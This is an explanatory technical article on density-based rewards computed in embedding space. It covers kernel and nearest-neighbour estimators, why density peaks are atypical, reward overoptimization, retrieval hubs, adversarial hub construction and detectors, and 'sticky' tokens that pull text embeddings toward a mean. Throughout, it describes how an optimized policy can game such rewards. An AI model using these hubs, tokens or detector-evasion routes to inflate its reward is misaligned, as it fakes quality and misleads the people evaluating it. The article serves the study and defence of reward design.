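# How optimized policies game density rewards in embedding space

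## How a density estimate becomes a reward

A density reward is a training signal that scores a machine-learning model's output by its position among other outputs. A neural network converts the output into a list of several hundred numbers, which are the coordinates of a point, and the reward depends on how crowded the region around that point is. Researchers use such rewards to make generated text or images resemble good examples, to stop a model from repeating the same answer, and to push simulated agents into places they have not visited. These rewards require only a set of examples and a way to measure distance, so nobody has to write down what makes an output good or grade outputs one at a time. However, a model in training can often move its point without improving its output.

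The encoder is the network that produces the points, and the point it assigns to a text, an image or a state of a simulated world is that item's embedding. Here φ denotes the encoder and z = φ(y) denotes the embedding of an output y. The encoder is usually frozen, so its weights stay fixed while the other model trains. Embeddings vary in length. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists 768 numbers for the small version of the language model GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3.

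The model in training is the policy, written π. It is a probability distribution over outputs: given a prompt x, π(y | x) is the probability of answering with y. (For a robot, x is the current state of the world and y is the next action.) Reinforcement learning adjusts π to make the average reward as large as possible:

maximize over π: E[ R(φ(y)) ], with y drawn from π(y | x)

The policy produces outputs, each output gets a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. R depends only on an output's embedding, so two outputs with the same embedding get the same reward, even if a reader would judge them differently.

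### Three estimators and their sensitivity

R needs some estimate of how densely the reference embeddings z₁, …, zₙ fill the space near z. A kernel density estimate puts a small bump on every reference point and adds up the bumps at z. With Gaussian bumps it takes the form that Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022) give in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*:

p̂(z) = 1 / (n (h√(2π))^d) × Σᵢ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / 2h²)

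Here d is the number of dimensions and h, the bandwidth, sets the width of the bumps. A small h makes the estimate jumpy and a large one blurs real detail away. The same h applies everywhere, in crowded and empty regions alike, which *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) counts as a disadvantage. The k-nearest-neighbour estimate gets round this by fixing a number of neighbours and letting the radius vary:

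p̂(z) = k / (n V r^d)

where r is the distance from z to its k-th nearest reference point and V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. (Some versions put k − 1 on top, to remove a bias. That shifts every log density by the same amount and changes nothing for a policy.)

The crudest option is to fit one Gaussian to all the reference embeddings, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

log p̂(z) = −½ D² − ½ log det Σ − (d/2) log 2π, where D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

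D is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each step in standard deviations of the reference data. A small move in a direction where the data barely vary can therefore increase D more than a large move in a direction where they vary widely.

These scores are very sensitive to small changes in distance. In the logarithm of the nearest-neighbour formula, distance appears as −d log r. With d = 768, shrinking r by 1% raises the log density by −768 × ln(0.99), or about 7.7 nats. (A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, a factor of about 2.7.) The estimated density therefore rises more than two-thousandfold when a point moves 1% closer to its neighbours. Doubling the number of neighbours within the same radius adds only 0.7 nats. The Gaussian fit is similarly sensitive. D² averages 768 over the reference data, so cutting D by 1% from √768 adds about 7.6 nats.

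For the kernel estimate, the bandwidth h determines how strongly the reward responds to small movements. If one neighbour at distance 1 dominates the sum, moving 1% closer to it adds about 1 nat when h is 0.1 and about 0.04 nats when h is 0.5.

### What the rewards pay for

The same formulas yield rewards with quite different aims, depending on which points go into the reference set and which sign goes in front.

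A matching reward is higher when outputs lie near the reference data or are distributed like it, much as an essay might be graded on its similarity to a set of model essays. The reward is usually log p̂(z), but it can also compare a whole batch of outputs with the reference set.

A diversity reward is higher when the outputs in a group are farther apart in embedding space. It can be computed from the average distance between them, without outside reference data.

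A novelty bonus rewards a single output for being far from a stored set of earlier outputs in embedding space. The bonus can be the neighbour distance r or −log p̂(z), with the stored outputs as the reference set.

None of these people has to do what the scheme's designer hoped. The pupil can copy a model essay, the photographer can include a shot taken with the lens cap on, and the walker can walk down every cul-de-sac in town without reaching the shops.

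*Density Matching Reward Learning* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2016) presented an early matching reward, intended to let a robot learn an expert's driving style without anyone having to specify the style. The method fits a kernel density estimate μ̂ to the situations and actions in the expert's recorded drives, then finds the reward function R, of bounded size, with the largest inner product ⟨μ̂, R⟩. That inner product is largest when R is proportional to μ̂, so the learned reward is the density estimate, up to scale (the kernel version also smooths it). In the track-driving experiments, the kernel version beat every method it was compared with at copying driving styles, and also on safety and stability.

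They also proved that the reward learned from the estimated density loses at most 3(R_max − R_min) times the variational distance between the estimated and the true density. A better estimate therefore gives a better reward, but the theorem averages the loss over the expert's own behaviour, so it barely limits how wrong the reward can be in situations the expert never encountered.

Eight years later, Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) applied the same estimator to text embeddings in *LMD3*, using it as a measurement rather than a reward. They tested whether a language model does better on test questions that lie in dense parts of its training data. They added paraphrases and exact copies of 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, to the training data of a model with 7 billion parameters. Kernel density and accuracy both rose for the leaked questions,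 and the density predicted the accuracy. When the training data included exact copies, density estimates with a bandwidth of 0.1 separated leaked from unleaked questions almost cleanly.

The results were less clear on ordinary pretraining text, with 3.5 billion segments in the corpus. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that denser queries were slightly easier for the model to predict when they computed density from each query's nearest neighbours only, but harder when they applied the same formula to a random subset of the corpus. Density in embedding space can carry real information about text, but which information depends on details that a reward designer might decide quickly.

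### Where the errors come from

Suppose a policy earns a high density reward with a bad output. Something went wrong in one of three places.

The encoder compresses text of any length into 768 numbers. This loses information, so different outputs may map to the same or nearly the same place. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of loss for rewards in general, noting that a flawed reward can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. A change in the outputs that people notice but the encoder does not penalize is a blind direction. No amount of reference data can fix it, because that data passes through the same encoder.

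Even when the encoder is fine, the estimator can be wrong where it has no data. *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation* (Zhao and Lai, 2020) explains how this happens with nearest-neighbour estimators. The estimate at z is effectively an average of the density over a ball that reaches to the k-th neighbour. In a crowded region the ball is small and the average is accurate. In the tail the ball is so large that it includes regions with very different densities from the one at z, and the estimate is too high. The paper shows that for distributions with unbounded tails, the estimate falls off so slowly that its integral is infinite, so it is not a valid density. Zhao and Lai correct this by truncating the estimate when the neighbour distance exceeds a cutoff.

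This error can be large in high dimensions. If the reference data come from a standard Gaussian in 768 dimensions, any two samples lie about √(2 × 768) ≈ 39 apart. An outlier at twice the usual distance from the centre lies about √(5 × 768) ≈ 62 from the samples. The true log density drops by 1,152 nats from an ordinary sample to the outlier, but the nearest-neighbour estimate drops by only 768 × ln(62/39), or roughly 350. The estimate therefore overstates the outlier's log density, relative to an ordinary sample's, by about 800 nats.

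More data would help in principle. For reasonably smooth densities, the error bound that Rimon and colleagues derive for the Gaussian kernel shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(2 + d)), with n data points in d dimensions. At d = 768, halving the bound takes about 2^770 times as much data. This is a worst case, and they get much better rates when the data lie close to a low-dimensional surface, as embeddings may well do. But that doesn't help with points off the surface, which a policy can produce.

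Finally, the encoder and the estimator can both be perfect and the reward still wrong, because true density is not quality.

### The peak does not look like a sample

Let p be the true density of the reference embeddings, and let the reward be log p(z). The policy maximizes the average of log p(z) over its own outputs. An average can't exceed its largest value, so an optimal policy produces only the output with the highest density, or any mixture of the highest-density outputs if several tie. The objective doesn't reward covering the rest of the reference data.

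One might hope that the densest point is at least a very good, very representative example. In high dimensions it is usually not representative at all. For the standard Gaussian,

log p(z) = −½‖z‖² − (d/2) log 2π

and the peak sits at z = 0. For a random sample, ‖z‖² is a sum of 768 squared normal variables, which averages 768 with a standard deviation of about 39. A typical sample therefore lies 384 nats below the peak, give or take 20. It also lies about √768 ≈ 27.7 from the centre, and so does practically every other sample. The chance that one lands within even half that distance is below 1 in 10^100.

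The density is highest at the centre, but almost no samples fall near it, because density is probability per unit of volume and there is hardly any volume there. The volume available at radius r grows like r^767, while the density falls like exp(−r²/2). Their product peaks sharply near r = 27.7, so nearly all samples lie in a thin shell around that radius. A point at the centre, with every coordinate exactly average, resembles none of them, and *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) observes that an outlier test could reasonably reject it.

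Used as a reward, this density scores a policy that always outputs the centre 384 nats higher, on average, than one that reproduces the reference distribution perfectly. The nearest-neighbour estimate still favours the centre by about 266 nats, because the centre lies about 27.7 from every reference point while the reference points lie about 39 from one another. Points that are close to everything also cause problems in retrieval systems, where they are called hubs. Real embeddings are not standard Gaussians, and an encoder that scales all its embeddings to length 1 rules out the centre. Even without that scaling, there may be no text or image that embeds there. A policy would then get as close to the centre as real outputs allow.

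A similar gap between a density's peak and its samples appears in image generators, so it is not limited to Gaussians. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) studied diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step, and built a sampler that steers towards the highest-density images. Depending on the noise level at which steering began, it produced blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, all with far higher likelihood than anything from the ordinary sampler. The training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a picture raised its likelihood, and on a set of face photographs, likelihood and the amount of information in the image had a correlation of 97%. These densities are over images, not embeddings of images, so the result may not carry over to embeddings.

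There is a known cure in theory. Kim, Jindal and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation with Neural Density Models*, start from an identity:

−KL(π ‖ p) = E[ log p ] + H(π)

The left side is largest when the policy's distribution equals the reference distribution. This divergence compares the policy with the data, unlike the KL penalty common in language-model training, which compares it with an earlier model. On the right, E[log p] is the density reward and H(π) is the entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. A pure density reward omits the entropy term.

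Kim and colleagues restored a version of the missing spreading term with a small weight, and used one expert demonstration per robot to train five simulated robots to move. With a good density model, all five matched the expert; the four-legged Ant scored 4,293 against the expert's 4,362. With a different density model, Ant scored 555, because the model had spurious peaks and the policy settled on them. When they almost entirely removed the spreading term, the policy concentrated on the expert's densest behaviour. The simulated cheetah then imitated the expert less closely but ran better, scoring 5,697 against the expert's 4,142. Collapsing onto the peak is harmless, or even useful, when what the expert does most often is also the best thing to do. That is plausible for a running task but much less so for essays.

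### Density depends on the coordinates

The argument so far took "the true density" of the reference embeddings for granted. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show how little that phrase pins down. Let f be an invertible change of coordinates, so that f(z) contains exactly the information that z does. The density at the new point is

p′(f(z)) = p(z) / |det J(z)|

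where J(z) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f and its determinant measures how much f stretches volume around z. Where f squeezes points together the density goes up, and where it spreads them apart the density goes down. Nothing about the underlying texts or images has changed.

For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, Le Lan and Dinh construct an invertible map under which the density of every point equals its score, and the map needs to alter only one coordinate. Such a map can give the worst essay the highest density, even with a perfect density model. Keeping the distribution fixed does not preserve the ranking either, because in two or more dimensions there is always a map that leaves the distribution unchanged and swaps the densities of two chosen points.

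Their illustration uses coloured pixels. Nearly all are shades of black and a few are white, and anyone looking at the picture would call the white ones odd. But the white pixels have the same density as the black ones, because they occupy a much smaller range of colour values. The pixels with the lowest density are a dark grey that nobody would notice.

An encoder can scramble density rankings even though nobody designed it to. Le Lan and Dinh grant that deliberate tampering with inputs is rare, and worry instead about accidental choices. A trained encoder contains many of these, since no one decides how much it stretches the space around a given kind of sentence. Whitening, which rescales embeddings so that every direction has equal variance and no two directions are correlated, multiplies all densities by the same constant and so preserves their true ranking, though it can change which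 points are nearest neighbours and therefore change the estimate. Nonlinear changes can alter the true ranking itself, and a second encoder generally differs from the first by a nonlinear change, if an invertible map relates the two at all.

Dividing the reference density by a background density fixes the problem, because the stretching factor cancels and the ratio is the same in all coordinates. Someone must then choose the background density, which amounts to specifying in advance what bad outputs look like. Working with text directly also partly avoids the problem, because strings are discrete and their probabilities do not depend on coordinates, but a density reward computed on embeddings loses this protection.

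Density in embedding space still tracks something real, as the leaked exam questions showed. But the ranking depends on both the data and the encoder, and calling an output "typical" because of its rank ignores the encoder's effect.

### What happens when a policy searches for the maximum

Designers check a reward by scoring a batch of ordinary outputs and comparing the scores with human judgement. If they find a decent correlation, they start training, but this check isn't enough.

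The correlation describes the outputs in the batch. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable proxy for the true reward as one that correlates with it on the behaviour of some base policy. In the paper's traffic simulator example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes among ordinary drivers, so average speed looks like a sensible reward. Once reinforcement learning maximized it, the correlation broke down and commutes became worse than under the base policy. The same happened in the paper's simulations of pandemic control and blood-glucose regulation and in its training of a language model. A strong correlation does not prevent reward hacking by itself. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), the score and the true reward correlated positively in three of four environments, even for the fully trained policies, and reward hacking still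 occurred.

Part of the explanation is ordinary selection. If the score is quality plus error, picking the output with the top score selects for both high quality and high error. When the two are independent and Gaussian with equal variance, half of the apparent gain is error, but quality still goes up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this to argue that error of this kind cannot make quality fall as the score rises, so when quality does fall, there must be another cause.

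They mainly suspect that optimization moves the policy out of the region where the score was accurate. If longer answers were always better in the data behind a score, the score would favour length without limit, even where more length no longer helps. Density estimates are especially vulnerable to this because their errors are smallest where the reference data are dense and grow with distance from them. Ordinary outputs fall in the accurate region, but optimization moves the policy toward the highest scores among all possible outputs, and those may well occur where the estimate is most wrong.

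Gao and colleagues called the result overoptimization, meaning that further optimization raises the measured reward while the intended quality stalls or falls. To measure it, they used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to imitate its judgments. When they optimized a policy against a smaller model, the large model's score first rose with the smaller model's and then declined. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reserve the word overoptimization for a strict decrease in true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues use the term reward hacking only when the policy does worse than the base policy it is compared with. A policy can therefore overoptimize for a long time, losing quality it had gained, before it counts as reward hacking by their definition.

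More data for the score postpones the decline, but the benefit grows slowly. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, where the score comes from M human comparisons, the achievable gain in quality grows at best like the square root of log M, and experiments with real reward models fitted that curve closely. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies the maximum gain by about 1.4. Nobody has established such a law for density rewards, which are fitted to examples rather than comparisons, but there is no obvious reason to expect extra data to help them more.

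The measured reward keeps rising during overoptimization, so the reward curve alone can't show that it is happening. Detecting it takes a second measurement of the outputs that is not part of the reward, such as human ratings or scores from a held-out encoder.

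## Points that are near everything: hubs in retrieval systems

A search engine built on embeddings uses the same distances as a density reward. It embeds the query, measures its distance to each stored item, and returns the nearest few. Engineers who built such systems for music in the 2000s noticed that a handful of songs kept turning up for unrelated queries. *A Scale-Free Distribution of False Positives* (2008) counted these songs in large music databases and found that they were very rare but tended to appear with any type of similarity model.

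A matching reward has the same weakness, because an output close to every reference text scores well whatever the prompt. Retrieval researchers have studied such points for about twenty years, so their results are a good guide to how strong the effect is and whether corrections work.

### Counting how often a point is a neighbour

The k-occurrence of a point x, written N_k(x), is the number of other points in the data set that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Every point has exactly k neighbours, so the average of N_k is always k. Only the distribution around that average can change, and its skewness is the usual measure of hubness:

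S = E[(N_k − μ)³] / σ³

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of N_k. The skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and large when a few points, the hubs, have very high counts. Because the mean is fixed, other points then appear less often, and some appear in no neighbour list.

*Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) measured this on 10,000 random points with k = 5. When each coordinate was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the skewness was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 1.5 in 20 and 5.4 in 100. With normally distributed coordinates, it was 19.2 in 100 dimensions.

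They also examined 50 real data sets, including gene-expression measurements and word counts from documents, and found that most were skewed in the same direction. Skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of dimensions and 0.80 with the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe the data without loss. They then shuffled the values within each column, which keeps the number of columns the same but raises the intrinsic dimension by breaking the dependencies between them. Skewness rose considerably in most of the high-dimensional data sets. An embedding with 768 coordinates may have a much lower intrinsic dimension, so its hubs are probably milder than those of a 768-dimensional Gaussian.

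Text encoders produce hubs. Peter, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Are we describing the same sound?*, embedded 150 terms that listeners had used to describe piano performances. Across four encoders and three neighbourhood sizes, the skewness ranged from 0.67 to 1.97, compared with 0.25 to 0.54 for random vectors. The test used a small vocabulary from one narrow subject. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) also finds that hubness rises with dimension, and warns that language models that answer from retrieved documents can receive irrelevant passages because of hubs.

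### Why central points have so many neighbours

The thin shell that holds nearly all samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian does have some thickness. The distance from the centre has a standard deviation of about 0.7, however many dimensions there are. Two random samples x and y also lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖x − y‖² ≈ ‖x‖² + ‖y‖²

A point with a slightly smaller ‖x‖ is therefore slightly closer to all the other points. In 768 dimensions, a point two standard deviations inside the shell lies about 38.2 from a typical sample, while an ordinary point lies about 39.2 from it. This difference is more than one standard deviation, because the distances from one sample to all the others have a standard deviation of only about 0.9. The inner point therefore has an advantage in every other point's neighbour ranking. Radovanović and colleagues prove that,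 for Gaussian data, this advantage grows with dimension once the dimension is large enough. In three dimensions it hardly matters, because a point's neighbours depend mainly on its location.

Real data usually form clusters, and hubs tend to sit near the centre of their own cluster. In most of the 50 data sets, k-occurrence correlated more strongly with closeness to the cluster mean than with closeness to the overall mean.

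Low and colleagues argued in 2013 that hubs come from density gradients rather than from high dimension itself, and *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) sets out the case for this view. If you spread points uniformly over the surface of a sphere, the hubs disappear, even in high dimensions. On the gradient account, a point's neighbours tend to lie on its denser side, so points in the densest regions appear in the most neighbour lists. This would also explain hubs in uniform data in a cube, even though the density inside is constant, because in high dimensions almost every point is near an edge and can only have neighbours further in.

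Both accounts accept that high dimension alone is not enough to produce hubs. Radovanović and colleagues, who favour the dimension account, list settings without hubs, such as points spread evenly over a torus, and explain them by the absence of a centre. The gradient account covers more cases, while the dimension account better explains why the effect gets so large.

A larger reference set would remove hubs if they were only an artefact of having too few points for the space. Low and colleagues argue that it can't, because the density gradient is a property of the distribution itself. This is a problem for density rewards, because any reference set with some structure has density gradients, and a matching reward rewards the policy for climbing them.

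Scaling every embedding to length 1 puts all the points on a sphere, but Salvy and colleagues found that this doesn't get rid of hubs either, because real data cover the sphere unevenly.

### The mean direction

Take the simplest matching reward on such a sphere, the average cosine similarity between an output and n reference texts. For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity is just the dot product, so the reward for an output with embedding z is

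(1/n) Σᵢ z · zᵢ = z · m, where m = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢ

The reference texts affect the reward only through their mean m. Since z · m = ‖m‖ cos(z, m), the reward is largest when z points in the same direction as m, and its maximum is ‖m‖. The average reference text earns

(1/n) Σᵢ zᵢ · m = ‖m‖²

which is also the average pairwise cosine of the corpus (counting each text paired with itself, which makes almost no difference in a large corpus). If the average pairwise cosine is 0.36, then ‖m‖ = 0.6. An output in the mean direction scores 0.6 and an average document scores 0.36. The policy gets two thirds more reward for an embedding that may resemble no document in the corpus than for a perfect imitation of the corpus.

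The gap between the two scores is ‖m‖ − ‖m‖², which is at most 0.25. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive the same identity in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* They measured the gap for three widely used text encoders on a collection of question-answering passages and got 0.23, 0.24 and 0.24, which is close to the worst case.

Subtracting m from every embedding would not fix this reward, because the reward measures only similarity to the mean. After the subtraction, the reference vectors sum to zero, so every output's average dot product with them is also zero.

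Rewards based on nearest neighbours or narrow kernels are less crude, because they can have a separate peak in each cluster. Li and colleagues showed how much that matters by planting vectors in databases of embedded text, adding about 1% to the number of entries. When all the planted vectors were at the centre of the whole database, they filled about 30% of the top-ten results. When they were at the centres of more than 3,000 clusters, they filled between 65% and 81% on one collection and between 30% and 59% on two others.

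These central regions are almost empty in ordinary data, both in the whole database and within clusters. Li and colleagues could fill them because they wrote coordinates directly into the database. A policy would have to produce a text that the encoder maps there, so their result shows how much reward a central point would get but does not show that any output can reach it.

### Hubs made on purpose

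Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, started from real inputs. Their main test used 25,000 captions as queries to search a collection of 5,000 photographs. They adjusted an image's pixels to move its embedding toward the mean embedding of 100 randomly chosen captions. No pixel value could change by more than 16/255, about 6% of its range, so the picture still looks much the same to a person. They then added this one image to the collection.

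With a version of CLIP, an encoder that places images and captions in the same space, the altered image ranked first for 84% of the test captions, averaged over 100 repetitions. With ImageBind, an encoder that also handles audio, Zhang and colleagues used only 100 captions to build a hub that ranked first for more than 21,000 of the 25,000 captions. The strongest natural hub in the collection ranked first for 102 captions. The share of captions for which a truly matching photograph ranked first fell from 48% to 11%.

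The measured similarities fit the derivation well. Two captions in ImageBind have an average cosine of 0.219, so a vector in the mean direction should have an average cosine of about √0.219, or 0.47, with the captions. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.454. Their altered image reached 0.392, whereas a photograph and its own caption average only 0.311. An image generator rewarded for similarity to its caption would therefore get a higher average reward by always returning this image than by returning the correct photograph. The geometric median and a trimmed mean of the captions worked about as well as the exact mean as targets. But when Zhang and colleagues aimed at the single most central caption, the hub ranked first only 12% of the time.

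The attack was much weaker when the queries were images too. In a collection of 200 bird photographs, the hub ranked first for between 4% and 20% of queries, depending on the encoder, though it still reached the top ten for 67% to 91%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because embeddings cluster by medium. Two images are usually more similar to each other than an image is to a text, so a hub needs a higher similarity to rank first. The bird result is the better guide for the many density rewards that compare text with text or images with images. However, a hub does not need to rank first to exploit a reward based on average similarity.

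### Correcting for hubs

Most corrections adjust the raw distance for how often each point appears among other points' nearest neighbours. Local scaling measures distances relative to each point's surroundings. One version divides the distance between x and y by √(μ_x μ_y), where μ_x is the average distance from x to its nearest neighbours. A hub has a small μ, so its distances to other points grow.

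Mutual proximity instead measures the share of other points that lie farther from both x and y than x and y lie from each other. A hub is close to many points, so its closeness to any one of them gets little weight. When Peter and colleagues applied an approximate version to their piano terms, lists of about eight neighbours agreed roughly 20% better with professional musicians' groupings of the terms, but shorter lists agreed less well than before.

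Salvy and colleagues adapted local scaling to judge image generators, a task close to what a density reward does. When a generated image falls within a real image's neighbourhood, standard scores count the generated image as realistic and the real one as covered. In a test on bedroom pictures, one generated image fell within the neighbourhoods of 64 real images. With local scaling, it fell within 4, and those 4 resembled it more than the original 64 had.

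The correction also reversed a misleading result. Guidance is a setting that should make a generator's images more realistic but less varied, so it should lower coverage. It raised the uncorrected coverage score from 0.64 to 0.83 but lowered the corrected score from 0.79 to 0.55.

Their method scores each generated image using only the real data, so the score doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. A reward would need this independence. But the method also rescales distances until the real data have roughly uniform density, which removes the information about where they were densest. A designer could therefore use it to check whether an output lies among the reference data, but not to reward outputs for lying in the densest part.

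Query-bank normalization is a correction for search engines. The operator keeps a bank of typical queries and records how similar each stored item is to them. If an item has come up as a top result for queries in the bank, the system divides its score for a new query by a term that grows with those recorded similarities:

corrected score = exp(β s) / Σⱼ exp(β pⱼ)

Here s is the item's similarity to the new query, the pⱼ are its similarities to the bank queries it matches best, and β sets the strength of the correction. Zhang and colleagues found that, with this correction, the share of captions for which a hub aimed at all captions ranked first dropped from 85% to 0%, and ordinary search results got slightly better.

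They also built hubs aimed at a single concept by using only captions from one cluster of related meanings. Such a hub ranked first for 100% of the captions in its cluster before the correction and 95% after it. All these corrections work by finding items that are close to too many things. A hub aimed at one concept is close mainly to queries about that concept, as any good result would be, and a bank of general queries contains few of those.

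One correction, query-bank normalization, requires new calculations whenever the collection changes, and a policy in training produces new outputs at every step. Li and colleagues tested corrections against their planted vectors and found that the corrections either significantly reduced search accuracy or gave only limited protection.

### Detecting hubs

A more recent approach is to look for hubs and remove them. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scanner that runs thousands of sample queries against a database and counts how often each item appears in the top 20 results, giving more weight to higher ranks. It then expresses each item's count as a distance from the median, because a few extreme hubs would distort the mean and standard deviation.

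The detection method also measures how widely an item's appearances spread across topics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the hubs aimed at all queries scored 0.92 and those aimed at one topic scored 0.06. Another check adds noise to the queries. Ordinary items tend to drop out as the queries drift to other topics, so items that keep appearing get a higher suspicion score.

Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs, built with Zhang and colleagues' method, in each of two image collections of about 5,000 items. In each, the scanner ranked nine of the hubs among the ten most suspicious items and all ten among the top 20. In a collection of financial text, the five most suspicious items were the five planted hubs.

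In a test with ten hubs aimed at one topic and fifteen harmless items that were popular across all topics, the scanner caught none of the hubs because the harmless items filled its short list. When Habler and colleagues restricted the queries to the targeted topic, it caught all ten. Scanning by topic is the main thing the detector adds to the older corrections, but someone has to divide the queries into topics and scan each one.

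Two of the detector's limits matter a great deal for policy training. First, it compares each item with the rest of the collection, so it works best when hubs are scarce. Habler and colleagues measured the chance that a random hub scores as more suspicious than a random ordinary item. When hubs made up at most 2% of the collection, the chance was essentially 100%. At 30%, it averaged 82% over five collections, and for computer code it was 62%. A policy that has converged on a hub may produce little else, so scanning a batch of its outputs could reveal nothing. Adding outputs to the reference set one at a time would be better.

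The second limit is that the method used to plant the hubs did not account for the detector. If a designer subtracts the detector's score from the reward, training also rewards the policy for lowering that score.

### What a policy can reach

Zhang and colleagues used their access to the encoder's internals to calculate how each pixel affected the embedding, then adjusted all the pixels accordingly. A reinforcement learning policy normally gets only a score for each output, and if it writes text, it cannot make tiny adjustments to a word.

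They also tried a search that used only scores, which is closer to the policy's situation. With up to 100,000 scored attempts per image, the hubs ranked first for 0.7% to 5% of captions and in the top ten for 15% to 23%. Finding a hub from scores alone is evidently far harder. A policy is also limited to learning from outputs it sometimes produces.

Still, these figures probably understate the risk. The search had to keep the picture looking almost unchanged, while a policy can change its whole output. A policy also learns from many prompts at once, and a hub raises the reward on all of them. Most importantly, training reinforces outputs that raise the reward even if they are well short of the maximum. In the example with ‖m‖ = 0.6, an average document has a cosine of 0.6 with the mean direction, and an output that raises this to 0.8 gets a reward of 0.48 instead of 0.36. Certain tokens pull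 the embedding of almost any text toward the mean, which makes such gains easier to find.

A held-out encoder, used to check the policy but never to reward it, can catch some of these outputs. Zhang and colleagues built hubs using three encoders and tested them on a fourth. The hub ranked first for about 76% of captions when one of the three was closely related to the fourth, and for 0.2% or less when none was. A held-out encoder should therefore come from a different family than the one that computes the reward. Even then, it may miss a policy that has drifted into bland, generic text, because such text could plausibly lie near the mean in any encoder.

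## Strings that mislead text embedding models

A policy that writes text can move the text's embedding only by choosing different words. How far a few odd words can move it depends on how the encoder combines the words in the text.

### From tokens to one vector

A text encoder splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each token a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token's vector with a weighted mix of information from all the tokens. The weights in each mix add up to 1, so if one token has a weight of 0.4, the weights of the others total 0.6.

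After the last layer there is still one vector per token, h₁ to h_T. Pooling reduces them to a single embedding. Mean pooling takes the average:

z = (1/T) Σₜ hₜ

Some encoders instead keep only the vector of a marker at the start of the text, and encoders built from large language models often keep only the last token's vector. Many encoders then normalize z, scaling it to length 1.

Repeating one token can pull an averaged embedding toward that token. If a text has 16 different tokens whose vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, their sum has length √16 = 4. Eight copies of another token, at right angles to the rest, add a vector of length 8 because they all point the same way. The pooled vector then has a cosine of 8/√80 ≈ 0.89 with the repeated token, which makes up only a third of the text. Real token vectors overlap and change with their context, so this example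 overstates the effect. When the encoder keeps only one position's vector, a token elsewhere in the text can dominate only through attention.

### Sticky tokens

In *Sticking to the Mean*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) took pairs of Wikipedia sentences, some similar and some not, and repeatedly added the Romanian word "lucrarea" to one sentence of each pair. The similarities computed with sentence-t5-base, a widely used encoder, moved to about 0.8, rising for unrelated pairs and falling for pairs that had started above 0.8. Adding "and" in the same way had a much smaller effect.

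The average cosine between two tokens of this encoder's vocabulary, each embedded on its own, is also about 0.8. Chen and colleagues call this average u and use it in their definition. A token t is sticky if, for all sentences s₁ and s₂ and for every way of inserting n copies of t into s₂ (at the front, at the end or at random positions),

|Sim(s₁, I(s₂, t, n)) − u| ≤ ε

where I(s₂, t, n) is the padded sentence. They set n to 8 and choose ε separately for each encoder. For sentence-t5-base it is 0.11, so any similarity between roughly 0.69 and 0.91 counts. Read literally, no token of this encoder could qualify, because s₁ might be the padded sentence itself, and then the similarity is 1. In practice they test the condition on sentence pairs from standard collections.

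Testing every token on every pair would take too long, so the detection procedure narrows the field in four steps:

1. Keep only sentence pairs whose similarity is below u.
2. Discard tokens that the tokenizer cannot decode or can never produce from text.
3. Insert each remaining token into a handful of pairs, score how consistently it raises their similarity, and shortlist the top 2%.
4. Check the shortlist against the definition, using all the pairs kept in the first step.

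For sentence-t5-base, this narrowed 32,097 tokens to 642 and then to 21. Because of the first step, the procedure tests only the upward pull. The evidence for the downward pull comes from the similarity curves of individual tokens such as "lucrarea".

The procedure found 868 sticky tokens in 40 encoders from 14 families, with between 2 and 103 in each encoder. The number did not vary consistently with the size of the encoder or its vocabulary. About 7% were control markers, such as the one that ends a sequence, and 22% contained characters from outside the English alphabet. Others were ordinary English words.

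Chen and colleagues conjecture that sticky tokens work because embeddings crowd into a narrow cone. If a token pulls a sentence toward a focal point in the cone, the sentence moves closer to distant sentences and away from its near neighbours. All 40 encoders had such a cone, some much narrower than others, so the conjecture could not be checked against an encoder without one. Chen and colleagues have more direct evidence that sticky tokens dominate the text around them. In the middle layers of sentence-t5-base, these tokens drew attention weights above 0.4 far more often than random tokens did, and the difference between the two kinds grew toward the final layers.

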